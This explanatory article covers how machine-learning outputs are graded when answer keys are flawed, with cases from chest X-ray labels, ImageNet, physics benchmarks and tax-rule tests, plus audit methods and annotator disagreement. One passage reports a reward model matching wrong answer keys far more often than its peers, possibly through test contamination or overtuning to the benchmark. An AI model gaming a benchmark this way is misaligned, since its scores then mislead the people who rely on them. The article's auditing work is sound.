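# Evaluating the correctness of machine-learning outputs when the truth is hard to check

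## What is a model's output checked against?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that people build by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. It takes an input, such as an image or a question, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or an answer. To find out how good a model is, its developers run it on inputs for which they already have answers and count how often its outputs match them. The count is only as accurate as those answers, and for many tasks that people now give to models, the answers are doubtful or do not exist.

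A model that looks for pneumonia, a lung infection, on chest X-rays takes an image as input and outputs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Someone has to supply the right answer for each image. The large public collections hold hundreds of thousands of images, far too many for doctors to read again, so their builders usually start from the report that a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) wrote at the time. A second program searches the report for diseases and records what it finds as the image's *label*.

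The *reference*, or answer key, is whatever people compare an output with to call it right or wrong. A label is the reference for one item of a dataset. The *ground truth* is the fact that the label should record, which here is whether the patient had pneumonia. Many papers use "ground truth" for the label itself, which hides the difference between a fact and the record of it. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether the output matches the reference. For a yes-or-no question, the grader can be one line of code. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the grader finds a match.

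The label on a chest X-ray can differ from the patient's actual condition for several reasons. The disease may not show on the image, the radiologist may miss it or not write it down, or the labelling program may misread the report. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example of the last error. A radiologist wrote of a patient with a fever, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation means that fluid or other material has filled air spaces in the lung.) The program missed the "no" and labelled the image as pneumonia.

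The first step fails too. *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients* compared X-ray readings with the diagnosis that doctors had settled on by day 28. Among 111 patients, the readings identified four of the eight pneumonias and wrongly flagged six of the 103 people without the disease. A model that reproduced those readings perfectly would be 100% accurate against labels taken from them, but 91% accurate against the day-28 diagnosis, and it would miss half the pneumonias. The study had only eight pneumonia cases, and its patients had no respiratory symptoms or signs, but X-rays also missed many abnormalities in a much larger comparison. *Accuracy of Lung Ultrasonography versus Chest Radiography* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients in which X-rays detected only 43.5% of the lung opacities that radiologists reported from CT, a more detailed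 scan.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. For the same 111 patients, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 103 times (93%), more often than the X-ray. Medical researchers therefore report both *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and *specificity*, the share of people without it who test negative.

Labels taken from a radiology report can differ from labels taken from the X-ray itself. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays without the reports and, separately, the 650 reports without the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They used a version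 that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For consolidation, the two people reading reports agreed with each other at 0.94, but the report labels agreed with the image labels at only about 0.22.

The labels differ because of the information available rather than carelessness. The doctor who wrote the report knew the patient's history, and without it consolidation is hard to tell from other causes of a pale patch on the lung. Fytas and colleagues write that the two references "answer different questions". Image labels record what a reader can recover from the picture alone, while report labels record what a doctor concluded with the whole case in view. The model that ranked first at detecting consolidation against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the report labels, so which model was best depended on the reference. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from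 Radiology Reports* (2019) had already found a similar gap. In 1,000 studies, it counted 239 reports labelled normal where the image annotations showed an abnormality, and 194 labelled abnormal where review of the image found nothing.

### Kinds of reference, from strongest to weakest

The sources used to check a model's output vary in reliability, and X-ray labels fall somewhere in the middle. The order below is rough, since a careful vote among specialists can easily be more reliable than a badly designed measurement.

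**A computer-checked proof.** Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author, human or machine. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement will never get a proof, so a true statement that differs from the advertised one is more likely to mislead. OpenAI released Lean code alongside 290 of its AI-generated theorems in October 2026. By Xena's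 count, around 38 of those files do not state the main theorem of the paper, though OpenAI had not claimed that they did.

The kernel is software too and can have bugs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels, a response to two investigations of such bugs in August 2026. One of these kernels comes with its own proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking code but not in the compiler that turns this code into a running program. A second version in another programming language guards against compiler mistakes. For most results, the remaining doubt is whether the proved statement is the intended one.

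An output can be checked against **a measured outcome** by letting it take effect and seeing what happens. This is easiest with code. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a function that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such a function is wrong if it does not return 5 for 15 and 20. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. One problem that Huyen reproduces from HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has seven test cases, and a function that passed those seven but failed on an eighth input would get full marks. Outside software, outcomes arrive late and have causes other than the model's output. If purchases rise after a shop installs a recommendation system, the cause may be a promotion the shop ran at the same time. The day-28 diagnosis of pneumonia took four weeks and still rested partly on doctors' judgement.

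Sometimes a model's output can be checked against an answer that a program computes from data. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, an experimental type of cell, and computed every answer from 45,441 records of tested devices. They fixed the tolerance in advance, requiring answers to be within 5% for a median and exactly right for a count. They call the resulting ground truth "mathematically absolute", which is too strong, because the computation is exact only about the database. A computed answer can still be wrong if a record is wrong, or if the query takes a mean where the question asked for a median, a mistake that turned up in the answers they were grading.

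A model's output can be checked against **an expert's label**. Huyen describes these labels as prerecorded judgements, which the expert makes once and the developers reuse for every model. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems with solutions. One formula can take many equivalent forms, so the team added numerical values to the questions and graded the resulting numbers. Two questions still left a convention open, and the team had to widen the answer key to accept the different choices that the models had made. Experts also make mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts.

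Some outputs are checked against **the majority label from several annotators**, which dataset builders use when one person's label seems too unreliable. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes X-ray labels made this way by radiologists who saw the images but neither the reports nor the patients' records. A majority vote can correct one radiologist's mistake, but it can't supply the medical history that all of them lacked. The final label also doesn't show whether the vote was narrow or unanimous.

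**A judge model** is a language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict. If it is given a reference, it only has to grade the answer against that reference. Otherwise it relies on its own judgment, which is a far weaker check. Han and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 both ways. With the computed answer key, its verdicts agreed with the correct ones at a kappa of 0.982. Without the key, kappa was 0.557, and the judge rejected 30.7% of the correct answers.

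**No reference.** A request for a good essay has too many acceptable answers to list, and an open research question has no known answer. A summary of a long book may be checkable, but only by someone who reads the book. Huyen observes that in such cases many teams look over some outputs and judge them by impression. Indirect checks are still possible, such as testing whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together.

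### Matching, being true and understanding

Suppose the model's output for one chest X-ray is "no pneumonia" and the grader counts it as right. People might report that the output matched the label, that the patient had no pneumonia, or that the model understands chest X-rays. Only the first claim follows from the grading. The table shows how an output's matching the label differs from its being true.

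| | Output matches the label | Output does not match the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is true** | The patient has pneumonia, and both label and output are "pneumonia". Counted right. | The patient has no pneumonia, but the labelling program misread the report and recorded it. The output is "no pneumonia". Counted wrong. |
| **Output is false** | The patient has pneumonia that does not show on the X-ray. Label and output are both "no pneumonia". Counted right. | The patient has no pneumonia and the label is correct, but the output is "pneumonia". Counted wrong. |

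Accuracy is the total of the left-hand column. A reader who wants to know how often the model is right about patients needs the total of the top row instead. The two totals can be close even when many individual outputs are scored wrongly, because outputs that get undeserved credit offset those that get an undeserved penalty.

The table also depends on the grader recognising a match when there is one. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls. The reference answer was √6P/18, where P is the weight of each ball. The model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the grading program gave it zero. Ansari and colleagues usefully sort apparent failures by where the fault lies. In a *model error*, the question and reference answer are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a *grader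 error*, all three are sound but the grader marks the model's answer wrong. A *benchmark error* is a fault in a question or reference answer in the benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions.

Even an output in the top-left cell, which matches the label and is true of the patient, does not establish that the model understands. Rafferty and Rajan point out that images from intensive care often show breathing tubes and chest drains, and that a model may learn to connect this equipment with a diagnosis. It could then produce a correct output without using any information from the lungs. Deciding whether correct answers of any kind could show understanding takes argument as well as measurement.

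### The same difficulty in older fields

Software testers met this problem long before machine learning became common. They call whatever they use to determine a program's correct output an *oracle*, and the lack of a usable one the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker described the problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). Some programs are written to find an answer nobody knows, and others produce too much output for anyone to check it all. Weyuker calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists or if using one would be impractically hard.

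*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on language processing from 1981 to 2024 and sorts their complaints about evaluation into 22 types. It lists doubts about whether human annotations are a defensible ground truth separately from doubts about whether a test measures the ability it should measure. Better labels would help with the first problem but might not affect the second.

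Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for this. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls the new test the *index test* and the benchmark for it the *reference standard*. A reference standard with perfect sensitivity and specificity is a *gold standard*. Any other is an *imperfect reference standard*, and the distortion it causes in the results is *reference standard bias*. *Verification bias* arises when only some patients undergo the gold-standard test, perhaps because it is expensive or invasive, and researchers evaluate the index test on those patients alone. In the X-ray example, the model is the index test and the report label is an imperfect reference standard.

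An imperfect reference standard can make a good test look bad. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* notes that a study may count a correct diagnosis as false, and that this mistake then carries over into estimates of whether the test is worth its cost. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that researchers who ignore the standard's flaws may either underestimate or overestimate a new test. If they know the standard's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct for its errors with algebra, provided that the standard and the new test make mistakes independently among patients with the same true condition. A model trained on report labels is unlikely to meet this condition, because it can learn the labelling program's mistakes along with the disease. When developers then score the model against labels from the same program, each copied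 mistake counts as a correct answer.

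## What does a score mean when the answer key has mistakes in it?

Mistakes in an answer key sometimes lower every model's score a little without changing their ranking, but they can also rank a worse model first. Which happens depends on whether the models' answers contain the same mistakes as the key.

Take a yes-or-no task on which a model has true accuracy *a*, and let *e* be the share of items whose key is wrong. Suppose the model's errors are independent of the key's, so that it is right equally often on items with good and bad keys. The grader marks an answer right if model and key are both right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also does so if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives

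observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a* − *e*(2*a* − 1).

Any model that does better than a coin flip therefore scores below its true accuracy. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time scores 93.1%, and one that is right 94% of the time scores 88.7%. The better model stays ahead, though the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.4. If *e* is known, the true accuracy is (observed accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). On questions with many possible answers, a wrong answer will seldom match a wrong key, so scores fall slightly further, but the models' ranking stays the same.

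A model's errors are not independent of the answer key's errors if the model has learned the key's mistakes, as a model trained on labels taken from X-ray reports can. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the key is wrong on 60 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right on the 940 items with good keys | 930 | 930 |
| Truly right on the 60 items with wrong keys | 60 | 10 |
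| True accuracy | 99% | 94% |
| Answers marked right | 930 | 980 |
| Score | 93% | 98% |

Model A loses 60 marks on questions it answered correctly, while model B gains 50 by giving the same wrong answers as the key. A model that was always right would score 94% on this test, so B must have matched at least 40 wrong keys to score 98%. Sixty wrong keys cannot reverse the order of two models whose scores on the other 940 items differ by more than 60 marks. A reversal is most likely when the models are close together, as the leading ones on a popular benchmark often are.

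Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that behaves like B. They studied how 114 models answered seven benchmarks. Six of the models were reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. On items whose keys appeared to be wrong, one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its large collection of public training data may have included the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which from the answers alone.

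### Label errors in ten standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made an early systematic count of wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a classifier to choose which ones to check. For each item, the classifier gave a probability for every class without having trained on that item's label. They then used a procedure called confident learning to compare these probabilities with the recorded labels and estimate how many labels were wrong. If the estimate was 500, they flagged the 500 items where the probability of another class exceeded that of the recorded class by the most.

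Five paid online workers reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (doodles).

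These figures are lower bounds, because the workers never saw the unflagged items. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, had 2,916 confirmed errors among its 50,000 validation images, or 5.8%. Experts who reviewed a sample of the unflagged images found fault with 16% of those labels too, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the real rate was closer to 20%. But in more than half of the cases the experts faulted, the picture showed both the labelled object and another candidate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses a later relabelling and counts a label as correct if the object it names is anywhere in the picture. Under that rule, 11.1% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so the estimate depends on what counts as an error as well as on how thoroughly people check.

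Northcutt and colleagues found that removing the errors from the whole ImageNet test hardly changed the ranking of 34 classifiers. But on just the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large classifier, fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. These images had little effect on the overall ranking because they make up only about 3% of the test. If their share grew to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

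Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the annotators' habitual mistakes, or that researchers chose model designs that scored well on the faulty labels. The selection of images probably exaggerates the reversal. The alternative labels came from a ResNet-50, so the set contains images where that model's prediction differed from the recorded label and the workers agreed with the prediction. This favours similar models, and ResNet-50 itself climbed from 20th to second. The team saw the same pattern among 13 classifiers on a different dataset, but there too the classifier that proposed the labels belonged to the family that rose in the rankings.

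### Six physics benchmarks under expert review

By 2026 leading models had low scores on several physics benchmarks, even though physicists found them very capable in practice. To find out why, Ansari and colleagues asked faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, to review questions from six benchmarks and attribute each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark itself. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on published exercises and examinations. Experts wrote the questions for the other three, which are HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and CritPt (on many areas of research). The scores below are for GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, averaged over four attempts, or five for the first CritPt figure.

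| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
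| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

On the three benchmarks built from public sources, the reviewers attributed only four of the 152 cases they examined to the model, and the other 148 to errors in the grader or the benchmark. Most grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose rule-based programs often rejected equivalent formulas, as in the rope problem. On HLE-Physics, the main problem was errors in the questions and answer keys. One question asks for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but the key gives −√2. The person who wrote it did the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the last line, where the answer should have been 2 − √2.

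Some corrected scores are more trustworthy than others, because the reviewers worked differently on different benchmarks. For HLE-Physics and the three public-source sets, they saw only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts in a preliminary run. That run allowed up to five attempts on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one on the others. Reviewers checked 250 of the 502 questions. Nobody checked the 252 that the model had apparently got right, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong key would have gone unnoticed.

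If auditors recheck only the answers marked wrong, they will find that 60 of model A's 70 were right and raise its score to 99%, which is its true accuracy. They will find that 10 of model B's 20 were right and raise its score to 99% too. But B's true accuracy is 94%, because the auditors miss 50 wrong answers that were marked right.

Medical researchers call the same practice *discrepant analysis*. They run a new test and an established one on every specimen, then run a third test only on the specimens where the two disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that this usually makes the new test look better than it is. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, drew special attention to the problem in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

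Guo measured the effect in machine learning, using the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that a strong classifier had failed to recognise. The answer key had no correct label for about 32% of these pictures. When Guo added the correct labels but still accepted the old ones, the best classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only correct labels and left out the pictures that had none, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the answers originally marked correct, 13% named things that were not in the picture, and losing credit for them cancelled most of the gain from the added labels.

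A further problem with HLE-Physics is that the reviewers removed 86 of its 202 questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 right answers. If all 96 were among the 116 remaining questions, the score would be 82% with no new right answers. The measured score was 78.7%, or about 91 right answers. Removing questions could therefore account for the whole rise if the model had answered almost none of the removed questions correctly. That is likely, since it had failed those questions up to five times in the preliminary run.

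Dropping a question that has no defensible answer is reasonable, and Ansari and colleagues note that the model often solved questions whose keys were wrong. If their verdicts are sound, 47.3% was never a fair measure. But 104 of the 116 retained questions (90%) were kept because the grader had already accepted one of this model's answers, so 78.7% is not a fair measure either. Reviewers on these four benchmarks also saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before reaching their verdicts. On the 196 questions that two people reviewed, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third reviewer decided the rest. Thirteen of the disagreements on HLE-Physics were about whether to blame the model or the benchmark.

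CMT-Benchmark offers much better evidence. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of the model's answers, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The repairs are the obvious explanation for nearly all of the rise in score from 61.0% to 87.2%, since the grading procedure did not change and dropping one question could raise the score to 62.2% at most. However, each question had only one reviewer. A repair may also make a question easier by spelling out an assumption, although reviewers were supposed to add only what was needed to make the answer unique.

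Excluding faulty questions doesn't explain the large gains on PHYBench and CritPt either. Removing PHYBench's 13 faulty questions could raise the score from 26.5% to only about 30%, and most of the remaining gain comes from a grader that recognises equivalent formulas. For CritPt, the physicists had no access to the official solutions and derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these solutions on 56 questions, before anyone had repaired the questions. Its official score on those 56 could have been at most about 40%, even if they included every answer that earned official credit. Without the official solutions, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the answer key and how much from the grader.

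Experts also made mistakes in fresh problems that they had solved themselves. Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished physics problems and at first counted several more failures than the one they finally reported. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and each time the corrected solution agreed with the model. Rechecking apparent failures can only raise a score, because it misses wrong answers that match a wrong key. Such a match is unlikely to happen by luck here, since the answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess, but a model and a physicist could still make the same mistake by relying on the same faulty published formula.

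### Faults in keys and scoring programs

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax law or an employer's policy, to particular cases. For part of the work, they corrected an answer key or scoring program and regraded answers that three models (Haiku 5.5, GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B) had already given. This avoided the problem of changing question sets.

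The largest change came from a scoring program that deletes decimal points before it reads a number. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, uses the program for a set of 96 tax questions. In one case the key was $259,487 and a model answered $259,487.13. The program read this as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the rules allow an error of about 10%. The program's formula for that tolerance was also wrong. Where the correct tax was zero, it rejected an answer of zero and would have accepted ten cents if it could read decimals. With both faults corrected, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 per model to between 87 and 91. Luna had been first of the three models by one answer and was now last.

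In RuleArena Tax, the mistake was in the answer key. One line of the tax form asks for a subtraction and adds, "If zero or less, enter -0-", but the program that generated the reference answers left out this step. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero and recorded a refund of $387 for someone who owed $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Haiku's accepted answers rose from 209 to 224, Luna's from 241 to 261 and Gemma's from 195 to 220. Because Xiao and Cai regraded every answer, they also found that one of Haiku's lost its mark, since it had matched the old, wrong total through other mistakes.

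An answer key can also be right by accident. DeonticBench supplies reference programs that compute tax from the facts of a case. In one case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows an exemption of $2,000 for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, which still comes to $4,000. An audit that compared only final answers would miss both mistakes. They matter if someone uses the program to train a model or applies it to a taxpayer with no dependants.

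Some of the faults raise the model's score. In a simulated office task from TheAgentCompany, an agent has to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right total but the wrong answer about the budget, and the scoring program gave them full marks. A reviewer who read only rejected answers would miss this. The audit also found records with identical inputs but different labels, which no scoring program can correct.

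Missing answers can also raise a score. ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents, averages over only the questions that a model answered in readable form. Gemma had no readable answer for 53 of 285 questions and scored 58.0%. When Xiao and Cai counted those 53 as zero, its score fell to 47.2%, and it dropped from just behind Haiku to just behind Luna.

### How to audit an answer key

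An audit should start with two random samples, one of answers that the grader marked right and one of answers that it marked wrong. If *s* is the model's score, *p* the share of the first sample that the auditors confirm and *q* the share of the second that they overturn, the estimate of true accuracy is

*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

For model B, a complete check would find that 930 of the 980 answers marked right were right, and that 10 of the 20 marked wrong were also right. The formula gives 0.98 × 930/980 + 0.02 × 10/20 = 94%, which is B's true accuracy. The two samples can differ in size because the formula weights each group by its share of the answers. A random 100 of B's 980 accepted answers would contain about five errors on average, and the chance of drawing none is below 1%.

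If several models took the test, any correction to the key should apply to all of them. If an auditor found the 60 wrong keys among model A's rejected answers and regraded only A, model B would keep its score of 98%. Regrading both would lower B's score to 94%.

Methods that pick out suspicious items, such as confident learning, help find keys to repair. Land and Bikel flag items on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones, and about 95% of their top 200 had wrong keys, judging by labels that another model assigned. But flagged items are a poor guide to the error rate of a whole test, because they are not a random sample. Hard items are an extreme case, since 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 of Guo's standard classifiers got wrong had wrong labels, more than five times the overall rate.

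The auditors shouldn't know which model gave an answer or how the grader marked it. They can solve the question themselves and then judge one answer at a time, without knowing whether it came from a model or from the key. This procedure works for both samples and removes the temptation to explain away the failures of a model they expect to do well. At least two people should judge each item independently. If competent experts still disagree after discussion, the audit should record the disagreement instead of forcing a verdict.

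An audit report should separate repairs from exclusions. Correcting an answer key or a scoring program doesn't change the question, so the auditors can regrade the old answers, and the number of questions stays the same. If they reword a question, they need new answers to it. If they exclude questions, they should give both the original number and the number retained, as Xiao and Cai recommend. The HLE-Physics result would then read "78.7% on 116 questions, after excluding 86 of 202", next to the original 47.3%.

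Repairs need checking too. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models rewrote faulty multiple-choice questions, and an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions. Auditors can also break the scoring program, as Li, Fan and Zhuang report doing in *Auditing the Audit* (2026). Their original program could read only 44% of one model's answers on a test and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing a different fault, they introduced one that made some of the effects they were measuring come out as exactly zero. They noticed only because they inspected each test's raw outputs after rerunning it.

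## What counts as correct when competent people disagree?

Auditors can correct an answer key only if they can agree on the right answer, and sometimes even competent, careful auditors can't.

People label the same item differently for three main reasons. Someone may be careless or misread the instructions. The item may be ambiguous, so that two careful readers interpret it differently. Or two people may interpret it the same way and still judge it differently, as when one doctor finds a reply to a patient too blunt and another does not. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term *human label variation* for disagreement that has a legitimate source. Researchers cannot measure this variation from a dataset with only one label per item.

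### What repeated labelling can show

Much of the evidence comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 pairs on a sliding scale. They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would form a single bell curve around the true answer. They fitted one curve to some of the ratings, then a mixture of several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single peak, but about 20% had a substantial second one, and the extra peaks tended to improve the prediction. Annotators disagreed, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

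People's ratings became more spread out when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context, first replacing single words with whole sentences and then with whole paragraphs. But longer texts take more attention to read, so some of the extra spread may come from mistakes.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. To exclude careless workers, they mixed in items with a nearly unanimous answer and blocked anyone who got too many of them wrong. Annotators still split on some items. For example, fifty inferred that a person gliding with a huge parachute was "falling to safety", and fifty did not. On other items, the larger group mostly agreed. Three of the five original annotators had inferred that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93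 of the 100 new ones said this did not follow. For two standard tests, Nie and colleagues relabelled only the items on which three of the original five had agreed, roughly 15% of each test. The majority label changed for 25% of these items in one test and 32% in the other.

A consistent split between two answers does not prove that both are legitimate, because many people can make the same mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* describes a 2020 study in which usually only one label was correct, but workers disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario.

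*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators who were asked the same question twice contradicted their earlier answers about 25% of the time. Some disagreement between people must therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently.

Researchers can also ask annotators to explain their labels, which can help separate errors from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this test, 188 of the 500 items contained an error. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to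 1.50, so much of the variation remained.

The method depends on annotators' willingness to admit mistakes. One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents. An annotator decided that this contradicted a price of $5, but later rejected their own explanation because the text gives only a minimum. Two of the other three annotators still accepted that explanation.

### Disagreement among experts

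*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in their overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more, as they split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the figure was 13.4%, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

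Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. The rest is hard to explain because no physician graded the same case twice and 94% of the cases had only two graders. When two graders disagreed, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have had a real difference of opinion.

A smaller study found out more about why experts disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute training session. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 for clarity about the limits of AI, while another gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In interviews,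 the first said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues call this conflict irreducible, but more specific instructions might have removed it from the ratings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians using a detailed rubric reached an agreement of about 0.77, where 1 is perfect. But a rubric that requires the reminder would adopt the first psychiatrist's standard. The psychiatrists could then agree on which responses contain the reminder and still disagree about whether a good response needs one.

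### Cohen's kappa

Kappa, the measure Fytas and colleagues used to compare X-ray labels, corrects for chance agreement. Suppose, for example, that two doctors judge the same 100 answers.

| | Doctor 2 accepts | Doctor 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1 accepts** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Doctor 1 rejects** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 80 answers, so their observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the answers. If they did so at random, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes the expected agreement, *P*ₑ, 0.68. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

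κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

These figures are close to HealthBench's, where 77% of physicians' judgements were favourable and the physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. If every case had two graders, kappa would be about 0.37.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each doctor accepted half the answers and they still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6. A low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree because, as Xu and Jurgens point out, it mixes the ambiguity of the items with the unreliability of the annotators. The choice of annotators also affects agreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a similar measure ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 on one task with the same guidelines, mainly because different people annotated.

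### How to score a disputed item

If ten annotators split six to four on a question, no single answer can match more than 60% of them. For a whole test, the limit is the average share of annotators who chose each question's most popular label.

The annotators agree with one another even less. Only 21 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten, or 47%, give the same answer. A model that always gives the majority answer would therefore agree with the annotators more often than they agree with one another, without having better judgement than any of them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing a model with the average of two experts' ratings.

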